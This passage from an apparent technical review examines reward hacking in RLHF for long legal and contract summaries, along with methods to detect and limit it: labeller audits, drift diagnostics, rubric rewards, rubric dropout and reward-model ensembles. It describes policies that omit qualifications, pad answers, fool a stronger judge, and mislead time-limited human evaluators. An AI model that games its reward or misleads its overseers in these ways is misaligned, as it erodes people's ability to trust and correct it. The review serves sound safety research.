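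Omitting buried qualifications is probably the most serious failure on long specialist documents, and it has the least direct evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards compress many qualities into one score, so very different responses can receive the same reward and the policy drifts towards the easier one. But in the ideal solution, equal scores alone do not cause this drift, because a reward margin of zero leaves the policy's odds unchanged. The policy will learn to drop the recall exception only if Summary B also scores higher for some other reason, such as smoother prose.

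An AI judge that compares summaries only on topical relevance may reward copying. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a judge was prompted to choose which summary of scientific papers better matched the main themes. It preferred an untrained model that copied from its sources to a fine-tuned one, perhaps because copied text read more smoothly. Copying is also an easy way to match the themes. A contract summary that copied one clause word for word would likewise be on topic, even if it omitted a relevant schedule. However, the judge preferred the policy trained with reinforcement learning to both of these models, so it did not always reward copying.

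A reward that favours brevity could also teach a model to leave out exceptions. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models as reward models by scoring each response with the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Every extra token lowers this sum. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 40-token answer scores about −28, and adding a 20-token exception lowers that to about −42. On a general test of answers based on retrieved passages, most of the models favoured shorter responses and judged conciseness better than completeness. For their legal test, the researchers divided the sum by the response's length to reduce this effect.

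Their AI-labelled legal pairs may also give models an incentive to omit exceptions. An AI model first judged whether each answer was faithful to the retrieved passages, correct and complete. For questions that the passages could answer, a fixed rule then chose between two answers by faithfulness, or by correctness if they tied. Completeness, which included any essential exception or qualification, counted only if the answers tied on both.

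As in LongReward's faithfulness check, Summary A could lose marks for stating that recall costs have no limit, because no single passage contains that claim. Under the rule here, it would then count as only "partially supported" and lose before completeness is considered. Such labels could teach a policy to leave out the exception because it requires an inference. Franzone and colleagues trained reward models on their labels but did not train a policy, so whether this happens is untested.

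## Detecting drift before and during training, 2025–2026

Developers can't tell from published experiments whether a particular contract summariser will learn to leave out buried exceptions, so they have to test for it. Tests of the labeller and the reward model can start before training, when a mistake has wasted only some labels. Other tests have to run during training, as the policy's writing changes.

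### Planting errors in long contracts

Huang and colleagues varied the position of false sentences in long answers. For a long input, a developer can vary the position of the evidence instead. The line about recall costs could appear on page 3, page 30 or page 58 of otherwise identical contracts, and the labeller would compare the same two summaries each time. It should always choose Summary A. If it does so only when the line is on page 3, it is overlooking later text.

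The developer can also delete the line. Summary A is then false and Summary B is right, although neither has changed. A labeller that chooses by detail or fluency will make the same choice for both versions of the contract and score exactly 50%, however well it does on ordinary pairs. A lawyer needs to check the edited contracts, because another clause may repeat the exemption.

### Matching pairs for length and style

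Suppose a labeller picks the better summary in 90% of pairs where it is the longer one and in 60% of pairs where it is the shorter one. The same labeller will score 84% on a test set where the better summary is longer in 80% of pairs, and 75% on one where it is longer in 50%.

To remove this effect, a developer could add an accurate but unimportant sentence about delivery dates to Summary B to match Summary A's length, then have one model rewrite both in the same style. The recall exception would then be the only important difference between them. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a related method, Evaluator Stress Tests, which changes the policy's outputs in controlled ways during training to find which features the evaluator responds to.

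### How many pairs should lawyers check?

Planted and matched pairs cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so lawyers should also relabel a random sample of ordinary pairs without seeing the labeller's choices. If they agree with the labeller on a share p of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% agreement, 100 pairs give a margin of about 8 points either way, and 400 give about 4.

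This formula assumes independent pairs. Reading sixty pages takes a lawyer a long time, so a developer will be tempted to use each contract for several pairs. If lawyers check ten pairs from each of 40 contracts, and correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between pairs from the same contract, the 400 pairs give about as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 143 independent pairs. The margin is then 6.6 points.

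Even a very large audit could rank the wrong labeller higher. In the earlier contract example, Labeller 1 was right on 74% of all pairs and Labeller 2 on 72%. Lawyers would have to check about 3,800 pairs from each to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two points. If Labeller 2 then improved from 90% to 95% on ordinary pairs, its overall accuracy would rise to 75.5%. It would then rank above Labeller 1 even in an audit with no sampling error, although its reward teaches the policy to drop exceptions.

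The solution is to split the sample by the kind of difference that decides each pair. The table shows what an audit of Labeller 2 would find on average.

| Pairs checked | All pairs | Ordinary pairs | Buried-exception pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% ± 9 | 90% ± 7 (70 pairs) | 30% ± 16 (30 pairs) |
| 400 | 72% ± 4 | 90% ± 4 (280 pairs) | 30% ± 8 (120 pairs) |

With the split, 100 pairs are enough to show that Labeller 2 is right on fewer than half of the buried exceptions. The reward changes sign at 50% accuracy. Distinguishing an accuracy of 45% from 50% would take about 380 buried-exception pairs. If exceptions decided only 3% of pairs, a random sample of 400 would contain about 12 of them, and the accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of 26 points. Lawyers would then need to look for such pairs, for example by searching contracts for phrases like "shall not apply", and weight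 the results by how common each kind of pair is.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide some categories for a split like this. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with an AI grader checking each answer against a rubric. They examined 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that three stronger AI judges all rejected, and used GPT-5.4 to describe what had gone wrong. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the grader accepted something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point or merely the right topic. In one subgroup, 16.6% of all cases, the answer made the main claim but, like Summary B, lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

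The mix hardly changed during training or between a weak grader and a strong one, which suggests that categories chosen before training will stay useful. But the cases all come from disagreements with the three judges, so errors that the grader and the judges share are missing.

### Tracking a trusted measure beside the reward

Once training starts, the reward rises whether or not the summaries improve, and KL divergence is not much more informative. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can exploit a feature such as a flattering tone with little effect on the KL penalty. Omissions can have just as little effect. If a policy that used to include the recall exception half the time stops including it, and nothing else changes, its KL divergence rises by log 2, or about 0.69. That is small compared with the KL divergences of 14 and 18 at which the summarisation policies of 2020 stopped.

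The developer therefore needs a second measure that does not depend on the reward. For contracts, this could be a test set of 200 contracts for which lawyers have already listed the exceptions. Every 25 training steps, the policy summarises them and an AI judge answers a short question about each summary, such as whether it says that recall costs fall outside the liability cap. The judge only needs to read the summary, not the contract. If half of the summaries pass, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a collapse in the pass rate would soon be obvious.

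Sahoo and Shenk tracked correctness during their experiment with a reward for legal style. An answer counted as 1 if it was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was missing. Their first diagnostic was a rolling correlation over a window of 128 responses:

correlation = corr(reward, correctness)

The correlation was expected to be near 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards 0 or below for a bad one. Its final value was −0.020. With 128 independent responses, the 95% interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.15, so this is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was near zero throughout training, so it is poor evidence of when the policy went wrong. It would have been more useful before training, as a warning that the reward had little to do with correctness.

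A high correlation can also be misleading if it comes from differences between prompts. Responses to easy prompts may be both correct and highly rewarded, even if the reward ranks the responses to any one prompt badly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts in which overall correlation greatly overstated how well a judge could pick the best of four responses. Because training depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the correlation should be measured within each prompt.

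The second diagnostic, the Regret Gap, compares how far the reward and correctness have risen since the start:

Regret Gap = (reward now − reward at start) − α × (correctness now − correctness at start)

The constant α converts correctness into units of reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training by dividing the covariance of the smoothed reward and correctness by the variance of correctness. If α were 2, a rise of 0.1 in correctness would justify a rise of 0.2 in reward, and a reward that had risen by 1.3 would leave a gap of 1.1. The final gap in their experiment was 1.097. The gap depends on the scale of the reward, so 1.097 cannot serve as a threshold for other projects.

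The calculation assumes that reward and correctness rise together in the first tenth of training, but in early tests they apparently did not. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If reward and correctness move in opposite directions during this period, α is negative, and a later fall in correctness makes the gap smaller instead of larger.

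Scoring missing answers as 0 also hid the collapse in accuracy. Average correctness on the 320 test questions (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the model had replaced both right and wrong answers with missing ones. Developers should record right, wrong and missing answers separately.

### Checks on citations and legal style

Sahoo and Shenk also tried two checks on the text itself. Their Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of extracted citations that look well formed. For citations to law reports, the check requires a known series, a volume from 1 to 600, a year from 1789 to 2025 and a page number no higher than 9,999. For case names, it requires only each party's name to have at least three characters. All 12 case names extracted after training passed, but almost any two surnames joined by "v." would pass.

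The average rate after training was only 0.107 because responses without a citation counted as 0, so the figure is not the share of citations that were plausible. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that developers must look citations up in a case database. A lookup would still miss a real case cited for something it did not decide. Similarly, a reference to Clause 14 can be genuine and still leave out Schedule 4.

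The Confidence Theater Score was supposed to measure how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. It combines citations c, legal terms l and words w, with average values before training of 0.25, 0.29 and 108:

score = sigmoid((0.40(c − 0.25) + 0.35(l − 0.29) + 0.25(w − 10.8)) / 10.8)

The formula does not put the three counts on a common scale, so the weights misleadingly make citations look most important. One extra citation adds 0.037 to the number inside the sigmoid, and one extra word adds 0.023, so a citation counts about as much as 1.6 words. Length therefore accounts for over 97% of the change that training produced inside the sigmoid. The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but nearly all responses had reached the length limit by then, so the score no longer distinguished between them.

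Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the reward it monitors. For example, a developer who rewards contract summaries for mentioning exceptions learns little by counting words like "except" and "unless".

### Dating the start of drift

A panel of stronger AI judges can also serve as the trusted measure. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their training grader with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the grader had credited at the current check but not at the previous one:

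exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, the separate health test, support the warning about the weak grader. The policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

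The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In four training runs, it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric is good. If a rubric for contracts doesn't mention recall costs, the gap can close even if no summary mentions them.

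A panel that uses the same rubric has the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together research on unreliable graders, reports that even after training with the strong grader, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. It also describes how a policy trained against AI judges that reason before scoring learned to fool the "gold" judge meant to check the results. Because a stronger judge is not automatically trustworthy, lawyers should do some of the checks by reading whole summaries.

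A developer can rehearse the monitoring by planting a flaw in the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They recorded two quantities:

- the average difference between the score with the bonus and the score without it
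- the share of high-scoring responses that had the planted feature

They defined the start of reward hacking as the first step at which both quantities passed set thresholds, and repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds to find the most common starting step. Six of eight runs showed reward hacking, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the planted feature was already more common in good answers. A summariser might therefore quickly learn to exploit a reward for "subject to the exceptions in the schedules", since careful summaries already contain similar phrases.

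Because the researchers know when the problem started, they can test whether a monitor detects it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs in one test. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 54%, and it does not measure false alarms.

### Disagreement among reward models

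An ordinary classifier reward model gives no principled measure of its own uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three models trained on resampled data and takes their disagreement as a sign that a response is unlike the training data.

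This works only for errors that the models do not share. Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If the parts are independent, then for J models

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(u)

If five reward models each have a total error variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from errors they share, their average score has an error variance of 0.6 and their expected disagreement is 0.4. If they share no errors, their disagreement doubles to 0.8, but their average score is more accurate, with a third of the error variance (0.2).

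Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the error that all the models share. If every model overrates Summary B by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if Summary B deserved that point. Five reward models trained on Labeller 2's choices would all learn to undervalue the recall exception, and their scores could still be close. Disagreement between models may therefore reveal a reward model's own errors on unfamiliar text, but it is a poor way to find errors in the labels.

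Recent evidence on uncertainty estimates is mixed. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined disagreement among models with disagreement among human annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. However, the experiments used control and decision tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, rather than text. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error, and using disagreement to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random.

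In one study's own tests, four reward models together gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Averaging five models still helped select answers to school mathematics problems. Compared with single models, it reduced the inflation of the winning score by 0.107 and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the result may not apply to a competent summariser.

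### Are people a safe yardstick?

All these checks eventually depend on someone who can recognise a good response. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still do this after a policy had trained on rewards learned from human feedback. The policy, based on Llama 2, answered two-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

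The researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. Both made the policy more convincing but not much more accurate.

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Human error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
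| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are two possible answers. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. To read the whole passage in three minutes, a person would have to read well over 1,000 words a minute, so most people could check only parts of it.

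Wen and colleagues also tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. In earlier work, it had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but here it did little better than chance. Success on planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect flaws that arise in training.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the original study's description of its training as a standard RLHF pipeline. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage during policy training, so the models could reward plausible arguments but not check them. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment. When they repeated the training, the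 policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered.

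According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because human evaluators with limited time cannot check a long text either. They also said that they had never prompted the model or explicitly rewarded it to deceive people, and that truncation is common in popular training software. The criticism still weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour, but not the finding that people given three minutes accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies.

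The disputed conditions could realistically arise with contracts, since a reward model may receive a truncated document and a lawyer may have only a few minutes. In Wen and colleagues' study, the correct answers came from three to five people with no time limit. Lawyers who audit contract summaries also need enough time, and a developer can test their reliability by mixing in summaries with known omissions. If the lawyers notice 24 of 30 such omissions, their detection rate is 80%, give or take 14 points, and they and the labeller will both be wrong on some of the pairs where they agree.

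## Methods for keeping the reward close to expert judgement, 2025–2026

Most methods for reducing drift address only one of its sources: wrong labels, a poorly fitted reward model, or a policy that exploits the reward. A developer therefore needs to identify the source of the error before choosing a method. To address wrong labels, LongReward splits the judgement by fact and passage, and LongRM takes its labels from shortened documents. In LegalRewardBench, judges did better with a reference answer. Most of the newer work on labels replaces the labeller's overall verdict with a rubric.

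### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists separate criteria for a response, each with a weight. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a task with one known answer as a rubric with a single criterion.

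A rubric for the supply contract could include "States that recall costs fall outside the liability cap". As with a reference answer, someone must first find the line in Schedule 4, and summaries get no credit for anything the rubric's writer missed.

### Legal rubrics in LexReward

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, developed rubrics for Chinese legal tasks. Legal experts listed what a good answer needs and compared models' responses with reference answers to find common errors. They organised the results into three dimensions:

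- Style is how closely the wording resembles that of real court judgments.
- Element is whether the response gives the right parties, facts, statutes and decision.
- Chain is whether the reasoning is in order, complete, correct and free of repetition.

A program calculates the Style score. For Element, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores each of the four parts from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Fixed rules determine the Chain score if the task prescribes the reasoning steps; otherwise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash determines it.

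To turn scores into preference labels, the researchers had five small models each answer the same question and scored the answers on one dimension. They then formed three kinds of pairs: the best answer with the next best, a high-scoring answer with a middling one, and a middling answer with a much weaker one. They discarded questions on which all five answers tied. A model can learn the finest distinctions from the closest pairs, but a small scoring error is most likely to reverse the labels on those pairs.

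Cai and colleagues trained a separate classifier reward model, LexRM, on the pairs for each dimension and first tested whether it could select good responses. On Element tasks, the five models' responses averaged 49.6. Selecting by rubric raised this to 60.3, and selecting by LexRM raised it to 66.3. A rubric often gives several responses the same score, and LexRM can separate them. But a general Skywork classifier of the same size, with no special legal training, reached 68.0. It was also within half a point of LexRM on Chain and about three points behind on Style. LexRM's result is respectable because it was trained on far less data than the Skywork classifier, but it does not show that a legal rubric produces a better reward model than general preferences do.

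The experiments also leave out the most direct comparison, which is to have DeepSeek-V4-Flash give a single overall verdict on the same responses. Without it, the results cannot show how much the rubric improved the model's labels.

### Training policies with LexReward

Cai and colleagues then trained separate policies for each dimension, all based on Qwen3-8B. They first trained the policies to imitate the best-scoring response to each of 1,000 questions, then continued with reinforcement learning, using rewards from either LexRM or a simple rule. The rule rewarded correct final answers for Element and Chain, and word overlap with a reference text for Style.

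| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (average of five tasks) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| DPO on the preference pairs | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Imitation, then rule-based reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Imitation, then LexRM reward | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

DPO improved results on average, but less than imitating 1,000 good responses did. On Element it gained only 0.35 points, and results on two of the five tasks got worse. Reinforcement learning with LexRM did best on every dimension, although it beat imitation by only 0.41 points on Chain.

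The Element result is the most convincing because it compares predicted statutes, charges, sentences and amounts with known answers instead of relying on an AI judge. Accuracy rose from 46.8% after imitation to 56.7% with LexRM on sentence lengths, and from 81.8% to 89.8% on financial calculations. LexRM had no access to the known answers when it scored the policy. This suggests that AI labels based on a legal rubric can improve the substance of a policy's answers as well as their wording, at least on short tasks with definite answers.

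The other scores are less reliable. The Chain score came from GPT-4o, while the Style score came half from GPT-4o-mini and half from a statistical comparison with real judgments. Experts helped design the criteria, but Cai and colleagues report no expert grading of the trained policies' responses.

### Does a style reward invite imitation?

The Style reward is designed to produce imitation. It takes five measurements of a response and compares them with the same measurements from 1,000 real judgments:

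style = −(d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + d₃/s₃ + d₄/s₄ + d₅/s₅) / 5

Each d is the distance between the response and the judgments on one of five measurements, and each s is a typical distance, which puts the five on a common scale. The measurements are the mix of legal terms, the mix of emotive words, the frequency of conjunctions, sentence length, and the use of common phrases of three to six words.

Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. Suppose a response has shorter, more even sentences, averaging 40 characters with a standard deviation of 20. Its distance from the judgments is √(24.7² + 25.3²) = 35.4. Dividing by the typical distance of 26.1 and then by 5 gives a penalty of 0.27, which a lawyer would receive for writing this plainly to a client.

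None of the five measurements uses the question or the source document, so a false statement about recall costs can score as well as a true one. The measure of legal terms also gives the policy an incentive to insert them, because it heavily penalises a response for omitting common terms even when the case does not call for them.

LexReward still differs from Sahoo and Shenk's reward, which rose with each extra citation, legal term and word up to a limit. LexReward sets a target for sentence length, so sentences that are too long lose points just as short ones do, and padding alone adds little to the score.

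The experiments do not show whether the imitation did any harm, because Cai and colleagues tested the Style policy only on style, and half of that test measured the same resemblance to judgments that training had rewarded. Testing the same policy on Element and Chain would show whether its legal content had suffered. Keeping the dimensions separate makes such a test possible and lets a developer give Style a small weight or leave it out. How to combine the three remains unsolved. When the researchers merged their reward models into one, accuracy on Style fell from 81.75% to 69.75%.

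### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric can fail even when the grader applies it correctly. In a medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, three strong AI judges preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but mostly preferred the original without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

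The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. A rubric writer can list the facts that a contract summary should contain, but not every false statement that the summary might add. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and no doctors compared the two models.

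Adding up separate criteria creates another weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical policies that missed the one decision that mattered but recovered the points by giving unrequested advice. One response gave the instruction to call 911 only after 2,165 characters of other text. As rubric scores rose, the answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by doctors' criteria that were not used in training.

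The same could happen with the contract. Suppose the cap and the recall exception each have a weight of 3, and four minor points, such as the delivery dates, have a weight of 1 each. Summary A includes the cap and the exception and scores 6 out of 10. A version of Summary B with the cap and all four minor points scores 7, so the summary without the exception ranks higher even though every point is marked correctly.

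Rubric rewards do not always lead to padding. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on instructions with expert-written criteria, and the policy's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its responses became a third shorter. The gain may be overstated, because it was measured on the same 81 prompts used to pick the best of ten checkpoints, but the shorter responses are still a useful counterexample. The criteria were mostly about following specific instructions, so extra material may have raised scores less.

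### Repairing the rubric

One repair is to group criteria that matter only together. In the contract example, a summary would earn the 6 points for liability only if it stated both the cap and the exception. Summary A would keep its 6 points, and the padded version of Summary B would fall from 7 to 4. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss in appropriateness. Making the answers shorter recovered almost none, so length was not the main problem. But with grouping, a policy that has learned to report the cap but not yet the exception gets no credit for its progress.

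*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) applies a similar idea to legal practice. A language model sorts the rubric's items into core requirements, optional extras, errors that should subtract points, and conditions that decide whether another item applies. But the original problem returns if the model classifies the recall exception as an optional extra.

If a rubric gives points for avoiding an error, such as claiming that the cap covers recalls, an empty page earns them. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by subtracting points for such errors and giving none for avoiding them. Its main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on severity. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, gives empty or trivially repetitive responses a reward of zero. A similar rule would have stopped the Icelandic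 summariser from earning rewards for empty lines.

*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* also used by far the longest inputs of any rubric experiment covered here. Its context window of 262,144 tokens could hold eight copies of the supply contract, and its tasks came from ten domains. GPT-5.4 Mini graded every criterion during training. The share of rubric points earned was both the training reward and the reported measure of success, so an omission from the rubric would affect both.

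A stronger grader helps with some of these problems. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. The stronger grader made fewer mistakes in applying the rubric but could not add what the rubric lacked. Two later methods therefore change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Both can fix only the defects that are detected. If neither the responses nor the rubric mention recall costs, nothing in the policy's errors would point to Schedule 4.

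### Hiding part of the rubric

A developer can make a rubric harder to exploit without improving its criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well organised" then earns a reward only when that criterion is kept.

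One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded responses to questions from separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: best score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
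|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical policy peaked at about step 240 and then got worse, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all late responses to science questions ran to the length limit.

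Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half of the criteria hidden, the science policy lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have produced a policy scoring 31.2, better than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

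Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse late scores than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a response good. When near-duplicate criteria are dropped independently, those that remain still reward the same feature. If three criteria all reward tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the reward for layout 50% of the time, and this version scored higher at every model size.

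If Summary A beats Summary B on only one criterion, hiding that criterion removes A's lead. Yang and colleagues show that dropout, which hides criteria at random, changes only the scale of the average comparison between two responses, but adds the most noise when one criterion decides the result. It could therefore slow the learning of buried exceptions as well as tricks. In their medical results, however, the largest gain was on criteria that tested whether the response took account of the patient's situation, where the pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. The pass rate on communication criteria barely changed. Detailed content therefore did not suffer overall, although the tests did not isolate pairs of responses that differ by one detail.

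### Choosing the label before writing the response

Rubrics help a labeller compare two existing responses, whereas *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the preference label before the second response is written, so nobody has to judge the finished pair. After a language model writes one response, the second is labelled in advance as better or worse, and the model rewrites the first to match. The instructions name qualities to change, such as coverage or accuracy.

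For the contract, the model could make a worse version of Summary A by deleting the recall exception. The label ranking this version below the original would be correct even if no labeller could have found Schedule 4 unaided. However, this works only if Summary A already contains the exception. If the model starts with Summary B and is told only to improve coverage, it may add delivery dates instead of the exception.

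Shen and colleagues report that reward models trained on such pairs predicted preferences more accurately than those trained with earlier methods, and that the resulting policies won more comparisons. They tested the method on Reddit summaries, general instructions and questions about Wikipedia passages. They note that the main risk is that the rewritten responses may differ from what a policy would normally write. A reward model could learn to recognise traces of the rewriting. For example, if most of the damaged summaries are shorter, it could learn to prefer longer ones.

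### Ordering the training pairs

Even correct labels can produce a poor reward model if the pairs are too hard for it to learn from. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this problem, along with noisy labels and a shift between the training data and later responses, as a matter of difficulty. They construct preference pairs at several levels of difficulty and train the reward model on them in a planned order. They report that the reward models worked better on new data and that the policies trained with them improved significantly, with no extra computation when the reward model scores responses.

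In a contract curriculum, an easy pair could contain an accurate summary and a summary of a different contract. Summaries A and B would be a hard pair. A small reward model might first learn that a summary must match its source, and later that a single exception can matter.

However, changing the order of the training pairs does not correct their labels. Labeller 2 from the contract example gets most buried exceptions wrong, so most of its hard pairs have the wrong label. An easy-to-hard curriculum therefore ends training on the least reliable labels. If a developer removes the hard pairs because they are noisy, the reward model learns nothing about buried exceptions. A curriculum makes the most sense after lawyers have checked a sample of the hard pairs.

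### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every training step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response.

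After each step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a new preference pair. It updates only the added component and the final scoring layer, which keeps the cost low. The training loss has two parts:

loss = 0.7 × preference loss + 0.3 × entropy loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the new pair. The entropy loss addresses a problem late in training, when the responses become so similar that their scores are almost equal. The scores of all responses to a prompt are standardised and converted into probabilities, and the loss is lower when the probability is concentrated on few responses. Because the scores are standardised, multiplying all their differences by ten would not change this loss. It mainly favours scores that make one response stand out, whether or not that response is the best.

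The tests used general dialogue and Reddit summaries of at most 50 tokens. The starting model's summaries won 42.3% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model raised this to 75.3%, and R2M raised it to 81.6%. On a separate set of preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. This is evidence that the updates did more than reinforce the reward model's earlier scores.

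When the researchers updated only the scoring layer, without using the policy's hidden states, the win rate for summaries fell to 66.9%, well below the result with a fixed reward model. The same procedure helped a little in dialogue. Training a reward model on its own verdicts therefore does not reliably help, and R2M's gain on summaries depends on the policy's hidden states.

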